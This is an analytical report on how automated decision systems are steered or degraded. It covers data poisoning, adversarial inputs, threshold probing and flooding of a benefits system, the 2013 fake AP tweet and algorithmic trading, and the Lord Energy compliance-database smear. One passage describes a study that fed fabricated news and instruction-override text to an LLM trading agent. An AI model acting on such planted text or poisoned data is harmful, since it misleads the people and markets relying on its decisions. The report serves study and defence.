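# Manipulating Automated Decision Systems to Disrupt Governments and Companies: Mechanisms and Documented Cases

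## How automated decisions can be steered or degraded

An automated decision system is software that makes or strongly shapes a decision about a person, a firm or a transaction. Some systems apply fixed rules written by programmers, while others apply a model learned from past cases. Banks use them to screen customers and approve loans, employers to sort job applications, courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and welfare agencies to pick out claims that look fraudulent. All of them depend on outside information, often supplied by the people the decisions affect. Anyone who can change that information, the software, or the number of cases that arrive at once has some influence over the result.

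*The Emerging Risk of Virtual Societal Warfare* (Mazarr, Bauer et al., 2019) warns that hostile states and groups will exploit societies' reliance on automated decisions. RAND, a non-profit American research organisation, produced the study with sponsorship from the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment. It defines virtual societal warfare as aggression that works mainly through information and targets a rival country's social stability. The term excludes military attacks and large cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. The study focuses on attacks that fall between propaganda and sabotage, aimed at the databases, algorithms and networks an economy depends on from day to day. Its list of techniques ranges from fabricated video to the hijacking of virtual-reality systems, and includes manipulating or degrading algorithmic decision-making. Attackers would use that technique to impair the daily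 operations of governments and companies, and to deepen distrust of institutions, polarisation and grievance, meaning a lasting sense among those affected that an institution has treated them unjustly.

Mazarr and colleagues imagined an intruder getting into a company's hiring algorithm, a bank's loan algorithm or a university's admissions algorithm and altering it slightly. The change would be too small for anyone to notice the tampering at once, but large enough to make the results look random and unfair. It would help the intruder that programmers often cannot explain why a learned model gives the result it does, and that companies keep the workings of their models secret. An applicant who receives an inexplicable refusal therefore cannot tell a sabotaged model from a bad one. In 2019 this was mostly conjecture. Mazarr and colleagues called the algorithms "at least theoretically hackable",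 and the existing practice they could point to was mild. Advertisers had worked out the patterns of search engines and designed their material to suit.

### The 2026 scenario

The fullest version of the warning is a fictional scenario set in 2026, one of three in the same study. In it, algorithms decide the punishment for teenagers arrested for the first time, direct hospital treatment and settle mortgage applications. Attackers make tiny changes to the algorithms that go unnoticed for weeks or months, a practice the story calls "tuning the algo". People believe there have been thousands of these changes, but security firms have proved only several dozen. Someone has altered a hiring program to exclude several minority candidates. A doctored cancer-screening program has produced thousands of false diagnoses, and a program that predicts reoffending has begun to recommend long sentences for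 people likely to reform and short ones for people likely to commit new crimes. Most of the tampering discovered is traced to private hackers, some of them trained or directed by organisations close to hostile states.

The networks in the story hold up fairly well against thieves and extortionists, but citizens come to distrust even the systems that were never hacked. Trade secrecy feeds conspiracy theories about how all the systems work. The narrator adds that little outside manipulation was needed to cause this. Much of the warning depends on that remark, which implies that an attacker can get a very large effect with very little effort, but the researchers had no measurement to support it.

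Mazarr and colleagues built their futures on research into real trends, but stated that they "are not predictions", called the dates somewhat arbitrary, and described the events as dramatised and in many details invented. They also warned against assuming the worst outcome. The arrival of 2026 therefore neither confirms nor refutes anything by itself. Evidence can test the linked claims in the story: that people can change the output of these systems, that the changes disrupt an institution's work, that public trust falls as a result, and that somebody hostile intended it. A real case may support one of these claims without supporting the next.

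### One benefit claim, from records to retraining

Ana, an invented claimant, is a shop assistant who has lost her job and applies online for unemployment benefit. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts public-sector systems like the one handling her claim into five kinds: hand-coded rules, learned models whose workings staff can read, learned models whose workings they cannot, general-purpose models, and agents. General-purpose models include large language models (LLMs), which read and write text and power today's chatbots. Agents carry out tasks on their own. In this example, Ana's agency uses a learned model whose workings its staff cannot read.

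*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) formally outlines an automated decision in four steps, which are measuring a person's features, making a prediction, making a decision and retraining the model. In a working agency, records come before the features, and an appeal may come after the decision.

Before calculating anything, the agency's computer gathers records: the wages that Ana's employer reported, her address in the population register, and the owner of the bank account she has given. She has never seen most of these entries and does not control them. Someone who wants the agency to refuse her can therefore tamper with the records rather than the agency's own system. For example, a resentful former employer could report that she is still on the payroll, or a clerk at the register office could change her status. The agency's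 software then refuses an honest claimant while working as designed, and other offices that use the same register may inherit the error. Data poisoning is the placing of false material in the records or training data on which later decisions rely. Security researchers usually use the term only for training data, but the wider sense suits public administration, where one false entry can decide a case without any model learning from it.

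The software next reduces the records to features, which are a few measurable quantities such as the months Ana worked in the past two years, the number of claims from her address, and the gap between the wage she states and the wage her employer reported. Pagan and colleagues stress that features are imperfect proxies. The agency wants to know whether Ana is honest, but it has only numbers that tend to go with honesty. Gaming means improving those numbers without changing the underlying fact, as a borrower does by opening several lines of credit to look more creditworthy. A forger can also use the normal channel to submit an adversarial input, which is shaped so that a model misreads it, such as a payslip image that the checking software accepts but a careful clerk would reject.

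Such inputs need not be sophisticated. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the catalogue of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, the fake web pages that trick people into giving up passwords. The investigators identified 100 adversarial samples among 4,600 on which the detector was uncertain. The attackers had used ordinary image edits instead of the optimisation methods common in the research literature.

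The model uses the features to compute a risk score, a number for how likely the claim is to be fraudulent. The system acts when the score reaches a threshold set by the agency. In the notation of Pagan and colleagues, a function f turns the features x into a prediction ŷ, and the decision d equals 1 if and only if ŷ ≥ ȳ, where ȳ is the threshold. Suppose scores run from 0 to 100, the threshold is 70, and d = 1 means a frozen payment. With accurate records, Ana scores 64 and receives her money. The false payroll entry adds eight points, raising her score to 72, and the system freezes her payment. She is now a false positive, an honest or harmless case that the system flags. The same entry would not change the decision for a claimant who started at 20. Small manipulations change decisions only in cases near the threshold, which is part of the reason they are hard to see in an agency's totals.

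An insider with access to the settings can change the threshold. If it is lowered from 70 to 65, every claimant who scores between 65 and 70 receives the same routine letter as a real suspect. This comes closest to the RAND scenario, but it requires access to the code, the model or its settings, which most outsiders lack. Outsiders have to infer the threshold from the replies they receive. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) points out that even a bare "Request denied" is feedback. Somebody who sends enough test submissions can map the range of inputs that a system accepts.

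Once the system has frozen Ana's payment, a person has to review her file, and flooding can delay that review. Flooding is a surge of submissions, honest or not, that exceeds what an institution can process. Suppose the agency's reviewers can clear 400 flagged claims a week and normally receive 350. If someone submits 500 invented claims a week and all of them cross the threshold, 450 files remain after the first week, quite possibly including Ana's, and 900 after the second. The closure of a large factory could produce the same queue from honest claims. Managers can shorten the queue by raising the threshold, but then they pay more fraudsters. Keeping the threshold where it is leaves more honest people without money.

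Ana appeals. Appeals and complaint channels are meant to catch mistakes, but attackers can also exploit them. Many institutions invite the public to report abuse, and a system may count a report as evidence before anyone has checked it. A few malicious reports could therefore freeze Ana's payment without changing any record. A flood of appeals can also delay hers until she has missed the rent. The decision is hard for her to contest because nobody can tell her what raised her score from 64 to 72.

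Some months later, the agency trains a new version of the model on data collected since, including Ana's features paired with her recorded outcome. If she gave up her appeal and the file lists her as a fraudster, the new model will rate people with similar records as riskier. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's decisions shape the data that guide its later decisions, and it can start without any action by an outsider.

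An attacker can also deliberately supply the data a system retrains on. Mazarr and colleagues recall Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations. Internet users flooded it with pro-Nazi comments, and it began to repeat them to other people. Insiders can do this more easily. *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hiring manager who uses tampered training records to make a system score certain applicants higher.

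Barreno and colleagues saw no defense without a drawback. A model that keeps learning can adapt to a changing world, but an attacker can use the same flexibility to shape it, perhaps too gradually for anyone to notice. Restricting what the model may learn limits the attacker but also reduces the influence of honest data. Among other things, they suggested testing the retrained model on a special set of known cases. This might catch a crude attack on Ana's agency but would probably miss one that changed only a handful of results.

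### Integrity and availability attacks

An integrity attack on the agency makes its system give the wrong answer in a case the attacker cares about. An availability attack makes the system useless or harmful to its legitimate users, either by overloading it or by causing many false positives. Both kinds can be targeted, meaning aimed at a particular person, group or office, or indiscriminate, meaning any victim or any success will do. Barreno and colleagues treated the range from targeted to indiscriminate as a continuous scale, so the cells below show only its two ends.

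| | Targeted | Indiscriminate |
|---|---|---|
| **Integrity attack** | A forger alters one payslip so that the agency pays one accomplice's false claim. | A gang files claims under thousands of invented names and collects on whichever ones pass. |
| **Availability attack** | Junk filings swamp one district office, and nobody in that district receives a decision. | Poisoned training data make the model flag honest claimants everywhere, until the agency switches it off. |

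Barreno and colleagues thought an attacker could realistically aim to force a system to shut down, and within two years researchers had found a way to work towards that goal against spam filters. Vassilev and colleagues recount that the researchers wrote spam containing long runs of words from legitimate mail. A filter trained on these messages then blocked more legitimate mail. Such an attack can succeed without getting any spam through if users stop trusting the filter.

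The two taxonomies classify attacks on people like Ana differently. Barreno and colleagues wrote mainly about software that watches a network for break-ins, where an integrity attack let something harmful through. An attack that shut one person out was a targeted availability attack, because it made the system unusable for that person. Vassilev and colleagues consider whether the system's output matches the attacker's objective, so planting a false record to make the agency refuse Ana is an integrity attack. The cases below use this definition, which suits public decisions better because a wrongful refusal can be the whole purpose of the manipulation.

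Barreno and colleagues separated causative attacks, which change what a model learns, from exploratory attacks, which probe the model for weaknesses without altering its training. Vassilev and colleagues similarly distinguish attacks during training from attacks during deployment. They also classify attacks by what the attacker knows and controls, which can range from the source code to only the ability to submit queries. They consider attacks that need no inside knowledge and use only the ordinary interface the most practical. In the RAND scenario, by contrast, the attackers rewrite the programs themselves.

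Neither scheme covers everything that could happen to Ana. Both concern learned models, so they don't cover a false register entry that is processed by a fixed rule. Vassilev and colleagues also exclude break-ins to the computers that host a model, which they leave to conventional cybersecurity, and flaws that cause failures without an adversary. They include attacks on privacy, which expose training data or the model's design. Those attacks can help somebody prepare a manipulation, but they do not change a decision by themselves.

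Bosri and colleagues collect research in which protecting a model against manipulation made it less accurate, or led it to leak more about its training data or to discriminate more. An agency that hardens its fraud model after an attack may therefore treat some honest claimants worse than before, and those claimants will blame the agency.

### Motives, and grievance without an attacker

Software receives an input without the motive behind it. A false report against Ana might come from a blackmailer, an official who wants a critic out of the way, or a foreign intelligence service that hopes citizens will lose patience with their government. Activists who think the benefits model is unjust might flood it to force its withdrawal. *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Albert, Penney and colleagues, 2020) points out that a face recognition system treats a masked protester and a masked bank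 robber the same way. The paper objects to computer security's habit of calling everyone who interferes with a system an attacker, since some are democracy activists or academics who want to know who is in the training data. It argues that extracting a secret credit-scoring model through an attack may be one of the few ways to learn whether the model relies on race or gender.

They also described how competition between attackers and defenders can leave people under surveillance worse off. In their hypothetical example, protesters wear masks and the state buys software that can recognise masked faces. The protesters then wear clothing designed to confuse the software, and the state switches to identifying people by their irises or their walk. Few specialists seem to have considered such cases. *Adversarial for Good?* (Albert, Delano and colleagues, 2021) examined the impact statements that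 researchers on these attacks wrote for their papers at NeurIPS 2020, a leading machine-learning conference. Most of the researchers assumed that attackers are bad and defenders good, and that a robust system is desirable whatever its use.

Good motives do not reduce the harm to bystanders, though. A protest that floods the agency delays Ana's payment as long as a criminal flood of the same size. Motive matters because it affects the remedy, which may be prosecution, a diplomatic response or the repeal of a bad rule. It also determines how far a case supports the RAND warning, which concerns hostile actors who want disruption or distrust. A thief who empties a benefit fund may cause plenty of both without intending to, which would show that the system is vulnerable but not that anyone attacks it for those purposes.

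Proof of motive is hard to find. Mazarr and colleagues expected this because they thought states would work through private hackers and loose networks to avoid attribution. This is plausible, but it also makes the warning hard to refute. Someone convinced of it can suspect a government behind any criminal, and evidence that a hostile state benefited from an incident does not prove that the state arranged it.

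Automated decisions can cause grievances without an attacker. Rystrøm and colleagues describe a hand-coded rule that denies benefits to any applicant whose record shows more than six months of continuous unemployment. The rule may shut out women who took maternity leave, even though officials can read it and nobody has tampered with it. Mazarr and colleagues expected resentment to grow simply because companies would not disclose how their systems reach decisions. Some of the distrust that follows a manipulation may therefore predate it.

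In 2025, Bosri and colleagues presented 777 people in the United States with imagined decisions on medical insurance, hiring, prison sentences or mortgages. Participants preferred a human decision-maker in three of the four settings, and they tended to regard both unfair and manipulated results as failures of accuracy. If the public draws no firm line between a biased system and a hacked one, distrust could well spread from one to the other, as it does in the RAND story. But the survey collected opinions about hypothetical cases. A proper test of the story would measure people's trust before and after a real manipulation.

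### The choice of cases

To be included, each of the ten cases below had to involve a named system, a documented manipulation and a traceable effect. Naming the system helps avoid vague claims about "algorithms". Rystrøm and colleagues examined recent, much-cited research on AI in public administration and found that 31 per cent of the papers motivated their work with one kind of system but studied another, and that 41 per cent drew conclusions broader than the system they studied could support. The manipulation must be documented because a strange result does not prove that somebody interfered. The effect must be something like a market fall or a closed account that the record connects to the manipulation, since many attempts change nothing.

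The Dutch childcare benefits scandal fits this topic less well than the other cases because the tax authority's own rules and software caused most of the harm. It is mainly useful as a comparison with cases in which somebody set out to manipulate a system.

These conditions also bias the selection toward manipulations that somebody noticed, whereas the RAND scenario depends on changes that nobody notices for months. Ten cases can show that a method of manipulation exists and what happened when someone used it, but not how often people use it. The shortage of hidden sabotage in the public record is only weak evidence that none occurs.

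## The false Associated Press tweet and automated trading

Trading programs are automated decision systems that buy and sell shares, often faster than a person can read a headline, and some use news as an input. On 23 April 2013 hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, and falsely posted that there had been two explosions in the White House and that President Barack Obama was injured. US share prices fell by about 1 per cent and recovered within minutes. The hackers did not need to break into an exchange, a broker or a trading program.

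### From the tweet to the recovery

The tweet appeared at 13:07:50 New York time, according to *Fast Traders Make a Quick Buck* (Baldauf and Mollner, 2016). The S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies, then stood at about 1,578, Bloomberg reported in *Fake Tweet Erasing $136 Billion Shows Markets Need Humans* (Wang, Kisling and Lam, 2013). By 13:10 it had fallen about 0.95 per cent, to 1,563.03. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, which covers 30 large companies, lost about 145 points. The VIX, an index of how much traders expect share prices to swing, rose sharply from 13.6 to 14.87. Oil prices also fell, and investors moved money into US government bonds (Associated Press, 2013).

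Journalists on Twitter were the first to deny the story. At 13:10:02 the AP writer Sam Hananel asked people to ignore the tweet, and four seconds later Evan McMorris-Santoro, a White House correspondent, posted from the White House basement that the account seemed to have been hacked. Prices began to recover at about that moment. The recovery was well under way when the AP issued its formal statement at 13:12. Twitter suspended the account after 15 minutes and about 4,000 retweets, according to ABC News' *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House* (2013). The S&P 500 closed at 1,578.78, up 1 per cent on the day.

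DW reported in *Hoax AP tweet causes panic* that the false story never ran on the AP's main product, the news wire that newsrooms around the world rely on. Anyone who checked the wire would have had reason to doubt the tweet.

The usual estimate of the paper loss is $136 billion, or $136.5 billion in the Reuters data that Daily Maverick (2013) published. WatersTechnology's *Post 'Hash Crash,' Social Media Traders Experience Trust Issues* put it at $121 billion. These figures measure the fall in the companies' paper value at the index's lowest point, not the value of shares sold. Dawn's *How a phony tweet and computer trades sank stocks* confused the two when it reported that investors had unloaded $134 billion worth of shares. A few trades at lower prices can reduce the paper value of every share in a company, including those nobody sold.

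The Syrian Electronic Army, a hacker group that supported Syrian president Bashar al-Assad, claimed responsibility for the tweet. US prosecutors filed criminal complaints against two alleged members, Ahmad Umar Agha and Firas Dardar, in 2014 and unsealed them in 2016. Prosecutors alleged that the two tricked email users into giving up usernames and passwords and then sent the AP tweet, CTV News reported in *US indicts 3 members of Syrian Electronic Army for hacking*. In May 2018 a grand jury indicted both men on 11 counts. They were still at large, and prosecutors sought the indictment because a five-year time limit on some of the crimes was about to expire, according to The Washington Times (2018). A third Syrian, Peter Romar, had pleaded guilty to related crimes in 2016.

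The Justice Department announced charges in *Computer Hacking Conspiracy Charges Unsealed Against Members of Syrian Electronic Army* that included taking part in a hoax about a terrorist attack. Such a hoax is a crime whether or not it affects share prices, so the charge does not show whether the hackers intended or expected to move the market. They attacked many news organisations in those years, and they may have wanted mainly to embarrass the Associated Press.

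### How a headline becomes an order

Fortune's *Tweet retreat* (2013) explains how trading programs commonly processed news at the time. Dow Jones and Thomson Reuters sold their articles in a form the programs could read, with words tagged and each given a sentiment rank. The program added up the ranks to classify the news as good or bad for a company or for the whole market. From 2009, the firm StreamBase let its clients feed tweets into their trading programs as well.

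Suppose a program counts "explosions" as −4 and "injured" as −3, and sells when the total is −5 or lower. The AP tweet scores −7, so the program sends an order to sell. A true report with the same words would also score −7. The hackers could therefore cause a wrong decision in a program that was working as designed, so the tweet was in effect an integrity attack on any program that read it.

A simpler program only looks for combinations such as "explosion" and "White House" from a source it treats as reliable. *Hoax Shows Growth in Algorithmic Trading* (Rogow, 2013), a Wall Street Journal article, quotes a senior programmer who thought any computer science student could write one in less than a day. More careful firms had their programs check a tweet against dozens of other signals, including where it was sent from, how the wider market was behaving and what other verified sources were reporting.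 Rogow reports that when nothing confirmed the AP tweet, those programs shut themselves off and their owners missed the crash.

Once prices begin to fall, programs that have never processed the tweet can push them further. An exchange keeps a list of standing offers to buy and sell. Many of these come from market makers, firms that offer to do both and earn the small gap between the two prices. Suppose there are offers to buy 1,000 shares at each of three prices: $100.00, $99.90 and $99.80. A sale of 1,000 shares uses up the first offer and leaves $99.90 as the best remaining price. If nervous market makers had already cancelled half the offers at each price, the same sale would use up the first two levels and leave $99.80 as the best price, doubling the fall.

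The lower price can then trigger stop-loss orders, which investors place in advance to sell a share automatically if it falls to a chosen price. Other programs follow trends and sell because the price is dropping. Jonathan Corpina, a trader on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange, described this to Bloomberg as a "snowball effect". He thought programs that read headlines might have started the selling. Others then joined in while computers cancelled their offers to buy.

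Safeguards did not stop the fall because, as Wang and colleagues explain, exchanges paused trading in most shares only after a drop of 10 per cent in five minutes. Large companies such as Apple and Exxon Mobil lost about 1 per cent.

### Separating machine selling from human selling

Many people immediately concluded that computers had caused the crash. Dawn reported that most of the sellers were machines. Rick Fier, an equity trader who bought shares while prices were falling, told Bloomberg that no human had believed the story. But Fier could not see who was selling to him. Rogow stated as fact that a keyword program had set off the selling, but the same article reported that regulators had not identified the firm or firms involved.

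Eric Hunsader, who ran the market research firm Nanex, thought people had sold first. He told Fortune that the first high-frequency firms, whose computers trade in fractions of a second, reacted 15 seconds after the tweet. A program built to trade on tweets should have needed only milliseconds, while 15 seconds is about how long a person would take to read one line and press a key. He also pointed out that most programs respond only to particular kinds of news, such as the monthly jobs figures. He believed that computers joined in once the selling had begun, perhaps more readily because they had already processed the bad news.

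The gap is good evidence but not conclusive, because a program that waited for retweets to accumulate would also have been slow. The timestamps may also be unreliable. Baldauf and Mollner were unsure how Twitter's timestamps lined up with the Toronto Stock Exchange's, so they began their measurement ten seconds before the tweet. A ten-second error in Hunsader's American data would remove most of his gap.

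A later comparison supports him, though. Scharnowski (2026), in *Social media, high-frequency trading, and market making after-hours*, examined how a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 responded to President Donald Trump's tweets between January and November 2020. Price swings increased less than a second after a tweet and returned to normal after about ten seconds. Offers to buy and sell thinned out and recovered at the same pace. People cannot react that quickly, so programs must have been reading the tweets. If many programs had been reading the AP's account in 2013, prices should have moved almost at once. The comparison is imperfect because by 2020 trading firms had good reason to watch Trump's account.

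The most detailed evidence on who traded comes from Toronto, where the exchange recorded the brokers on each side of most trades. The largest Toronto fund tracking the S&P 500 lost 0.95 per cent in just over two minutes. Baldauf and Mollner ranked 90 participants by speed, based on their behaviour earlier that day, and looked at whose standing offers other traders accepted. In the first moments, relative to usual levels, a typical faster participant had 11.55 fewer lots accepted per second than a slower one (a lot is usually 100 shares), because faster participants had cancelled their outdated offers before other traders could accept them. Over roughly the next two minutes, they had 46.29 more lots accepted per second than slower ones because they were quicker to post offers at the new prices.

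This is solid evidence that fast computers withdrew their offers and left slower traders exposed. It does not show who sold first, because the economists studied the standing offers and not the orders that traded against them. Each participant was a broker that might represent both a bank's small savers and a high-frequency firm, and only two of the 90 were in the fastest group.

Karppi and Crawford, who are more cautious than most of the journalists, write in *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash* that the event's speed and the algorithms' secrecy make causal claims difficult. That still seems right for the first few seconds. To settle the question, an investigator would need to match each early order to the firm that sent it and to the news feed that firm was using. US regulators could demand such records, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees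 futures markets, did examine trading in 28 futures contracts over the five minutes around the fall, according to The Daily Dot. Based on the public evidence, computers very probably made the drop faster and deeper, but the claim that they started it is still a guess.

### Later false signals

Several false reports have moved markets since then, and not all of them were attacks. On 22 May 2023 a fake photograph of an explosion near the Pentagon spread on social media, and the S&P 500 dipped by about 0.3 per cent before rebounding. Bloomberg Law's *Fake AI Photo of Pentagon Blast Went Viral, Tripped Stocks* (2023) called it possibly the first AI-generated image to move the market. Dogwood's *Fake image of Pentagon explosion briefly sends jitters through stock market* reports that the Russian state broadcaster RT repeated the claim, as did an account with a verification badge that falsely suggested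 a link to Bloomberg News. Whoever fabricated the picture may not have intended to affect share prices. RT's motive is also unclear, since it could have repeated the claim out of carelessness or hostility.

The motive is much clearer in the case of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US share-market regulator. In January 2024 hackers took over its account on X (formerly Twitter) and falsely announced that the SEC had approved funds that hold bitcoin, a decision investors were waiting for. Bitcoin rose by about $1,000, then fell by more than $2,000 after the announcement was revealed to be false (CoinDesk, 2025). Eric Council Jr. of Alabama had used a fake identity card to take over a phone number that gave access to the account, and his accomplices wrote the post. He pleaded guilty and was sentenced to 14 months in prison. The Justice Department's *Alabama Man Sentenced in Hack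 of SEC X Account* describes the purpose of the conspiracy as manipulating the value of bitcoin. The plot was therefore a deliberate attack on a price, probably for profit, and resembled the attacks RAND feared only in its method.

The largest swing followed a mistaken headline on 7 April 2025, when markets were already in turmoil over new US tariffs. The headline said that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause in the tariffs for every country except China. An X account with about 800 followers posted the earliest version that Euronews (2025) could find, roughly two hours after a television interview with Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser. An account called Walter Bloomberg, which has no connection to Bloomberg News, then passed it on to more than 850,000 followers. Share values swung by $2.4 trillion between 10:08 and 10:18, according to the market data in GBH's *How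 a false X post about pausing tariffs* (2025).

At about 10:15 an anchor on the business channel CNBC read the headline aloud. An employee wrongly believed that colleagues had confirmed it and put it on the screen by 10:18. Reuters distributed the story at 10:20 and credited CNBC, according to Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash*. Both organisations withdrew the story after the White House denied it. CNBC explained that it had been chasing news of the market's movements, so the rise in prices had helped make the headline look true. By 10:20 a program looking for confirmation would have found two respected sources and a rising market, all stemming from the same false post.

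CNBC and Reuters made errors, but it is unknown whether the author of the first post misunderstood Hassett or invented the story. The $2.4 trillion is not directly comparable to the $136 billion of 2013, because share markets were far larger in 2025 and prices were already highly volatile. Human traders also had plenty of time to act in those ten minutes, so the size of the swing is not evidence of automated trading's effect.

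Programs now interpret text better than the word-counting programs of 2013 did. In 2026 the American broker Robinhood began to let customers connect AI agents to their accounts, and other brokers followed. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, built a small trading agent on a large language model and added false news to the information it received about 15 US stocks. Over roughly 10,000 decisions, fabricated news changed what the agent did in 62 per cent of attempts, while text meant to override its instructions succeeded in only 14 per cent. The agent is supposed to act on news, so acting on a false report is consistent with its instructions. It also responded more to superficial signs of credibility than to the claim itself.

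The researchers counted any change in the agent's action or the number of shares as a success, which may make the attacks look more powerful than they would be in a market. They also wrote the agent themselves and ran it mostly on GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model that was old by 2026. But GPT-5, which is newer and more capable, did no better than GPT-4o against invented facts, which worked in 93 per cent of attempts on GPT-4o. Having several agents debate as equals helped little, but a hierarchy in which one agent weighed the others' reports cut the success rate to 9 per cent.

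Wang and Saxena also argue that thousands of agents reading the same feed could all make the same trade at once. This is a prediction, because their experiment tested decisions one at a time. In 2013, Hunsader made a similar complaint to Fortune, saying that the market had lost its diversity and consisted of machines behaving "like lemmings".

### Losses, repairs and trust

The companies in the index were worth as much at the end of the day as before the tweet, but some investors had sold near the bottom. Anyone whose stop-loss order went through at 13:09 had lost money by 13:13 unless they bought back in time. In his statement *Meltdown Moments* (2013), CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton thought high-frequency traders had probably made money on the way down and again on the way up, while others "got caught, lost money and then couldn't get back in", but he gave no figures.

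In their Toronto study, Baldauf and Mollner estimate that a faster participant gained only 0.79 Canadian dollars per second over a slower one from its standing offers, or about 110 dollars over the 140 seconds they examined. They valued everyone's shares at 13:10:00, just before the denials, because they wanted to study how traders respond to real news. A slow trader who had bought too early and held on would have recovered most of the loss a few minutes later. The estimate also leaves out whatever traders made by selling aggressively, which may well have been a larger amount.

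Twitter's security was an obvious weakness. Business Insurance reported in *Hackers seize AP Twitter feed, send market moving bogus message* that Twitter did not yet offer two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, although it had advertised for engineers to build it.

A week after the hoax, Chilton suggested tougher cybersecurity rules for trading firms, but the commission's members outlined no immediate action, the Associated Press (2013) reported. According to Firstpost's *Speed traders eyed after Twitter hack attack, US regulator says*, the commission's chairman, Gary Gensler, used the episode to press for a paper on automated trading that the agency had been preparing for many months. Exchanges were already introducing new limits on how far a share's price could move from its recent average, in response to the much larger crash of May 2010,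 which had briefly erased $862 billion.

Trading firms kept using social media after the hoax. Hunsader expected the hoax to speed up the development of programs that read social media posts, because firms had seen how far a single tweet could move prices. Scharnowski's results from 2020 suggest that Hunsader was right.

There is little evidence of how the crash affected public trust in markets. The day after the tweet, ITIF's *Robo Trades Distort Markets* (2013) argued that it would strengthen the belief that financial markets are no place for the average investor. This was the opinion of a technology-policy think tank, published before anyone could have measured the effect. A useful test would have compared small investors' confidence, or the money they put into shares, before and after 23 April. The closest available number is the VIX, which ended the day 6.3 per cent lower, but it reflects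 the mood of professional traders and is a poor guide to what small savers thought. The traders had evidently stopped worrying by the close, perhaps because they learned the truth within minutes, which rarely happens with a false entry in a lasting record.

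## Lord Energy and the database banks use to screen customers

Before a bank opens an account or extends credit, its software checks the customer's name against commercial databases of people and companies that may be involved in crime. In 2018 World-Check, one of the best known of these databases, briefly listed the Swiss oil trader Lord Energy under terrorism. The company lost the bank credit it depended on and declared bankruptcy in April 2019. Its owner, Hazim Nada, says that Alp Services, a private intelligence firm in Geneva, planted the accusation and that the United Arab Emirates (UAE) paid for it.

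Almost everything known about Alp's part comes from stolen files. In March 2021 unknown hackers broke into the computer of Alp's founder, Mario Brero, and took about 1.5 million files and 8 million emails. They offered the material to Nada for $30 million before giving part of it away. David Kirkpatrick used it for a long 2023 report in The New Yorker, which *Tentacles of Emirates plot attempt to ensnare Wikipedia* (HaeB and Kolbe, 2023) quotes at length. The French news site Mediapart obtained 78,000 documents and worked on them with other European newsrooms. Nada's lawsuit relies on more than 8,000 documents. Brero's lawyers replied that some of the documents were forgeries and that the journalists had built most of their account on false or imagined assumptions. Even if every file is genuine, many are Alp's reports to a paying client, which gave it good reason to exaggerate its successes.

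### From the first articles to the bankruptcy

Nada founded Lord Energy in 2008 to trade coal, grain, cement and steel, and moved into oil in 2014, according to Bloomberg's *Oil Trader Sues UAE Claiming Smear Campaign Bankrupted His Firm*. The company did well selling Algerian oil to Asia, with revenue of nearly $2 billion a year. Nada's father, Youssef Nada, had been a prominent member of the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement that the UAE bans. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States accused the father of financing al-Qaeda, which he denied, and he remained on terrorism lists for over a decade. The son says he has never had anything to do with the Brotherhood, but his family name made an accusation against him easy to believe.

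The hacked files show that Alp offered its services, which it called "dark PR", to the UAE in 2017, during the UAE's dispute with neighbouring Qatar, which supported the Brotherhood. *Alp Services*, a factsheet from the Bridge Initiative, a Georgetown University project on Islamophobia, reports that the UAE paid at least €5.7 million between August 2017 and June 2020, a figure it takes from Kirkpatrick. The money came through Ariaf, an Abu Dhabi company that Nada's lawyers call a front for the government. One Alp document sets out a three-step plan to publish damaging articles, get journalists to spread them, and then use the articles to influence banks.

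The newsletter Africa Intelligence published the first item about the company in December 2017. On 5 January 2018 the Geneva newspaper Le Temps reported that Lord Energy was a cover for a Brotherhood cell, and similar headlines appeared on websites with little editorial control. In February, according to the emails Kirkpatrick read, Brero asked for more money and proposed alerting the compliance databases that banks use, in order to block the company's "bank accounts and business". According to an invoice from May, Alp paid a freelance writer in London £625 for five online articles. They appeared under pseudonyms and accused Lord Energy of links to terrorism and extremism.

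An Alp employee also emailed drafts of hostile Wikipedia entries. HaeB and Kolbe, who write for a newspaper produced by Wikipedia's volunteers, traced the French entry on Lord Energy to an account that created it in June 2018 and edited nothing else. That month Brero told his client that "friendly moderators" had fought off Nada's attempts to correct the entry. Alp also added allegations about the company to the pages on the bank Credit Suisse and an Algerian oil monopoly. If HaeB and Kolbe have identified the right edit, the Credit Suisse passage was added in July 2019, three months after the bankruptcy, so it cannot have contributed to the bankruptcy.

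About six months into the campaign, an Alp employee using a false name emailed World-Check, expressing concern about Lord Energy's ties to radical Islamists. World-Check then put the company in its "terrorism" category. Kirkpatrick and the European reporters found the email in the hacked files. World-Check soon corrected the entry, but banks and lenders no longer gave Nada enough credit to trade. Nada and the journalists who investigated his case say the lenders withdrew because of the accusations. Lord Energy could not last long without its banks, because an oil trader normally borrows most of the price of a cargo until the buyer pays, and a million barrels cost about $70 million in 2018.

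### How a bank screens a customer

World-Check, which belonged to Thomson Reuters when the campaign began, employs researchers who read sanctions lists, court records, news reports and other public sources. They write a profile of each person or company that seems risky, with alternative spellings of the name, a category such as "terrorism", and links to the sources. Banks subscribe because the law requires them to know who their customers are, and no bank could read all that material itself.

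The bank's software then compares its customers' names with the profiles, both when an account opens and periodically afterwards. Because the same name can be spelled in different ways, the software accepts near matches and gives each a similarity score. Suppose it scores matches from 0 to 100 and raises an alert at 85. A customer named Youssef Nader might score 88 against a profile of Youssef Nada. A compliance officer, the employee who decides whether the bank can safely deal with a customer, would see that the dates of birth differ and dismiss the alert in a few minutes.

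In Lord Energy's case, the error was in the profile itself. The software would have matched the company to its own profile, so there was no confusion of names to clear up. Corrupting the data a system relies on is called data poisoning, and here it required no access to any bank's computers.

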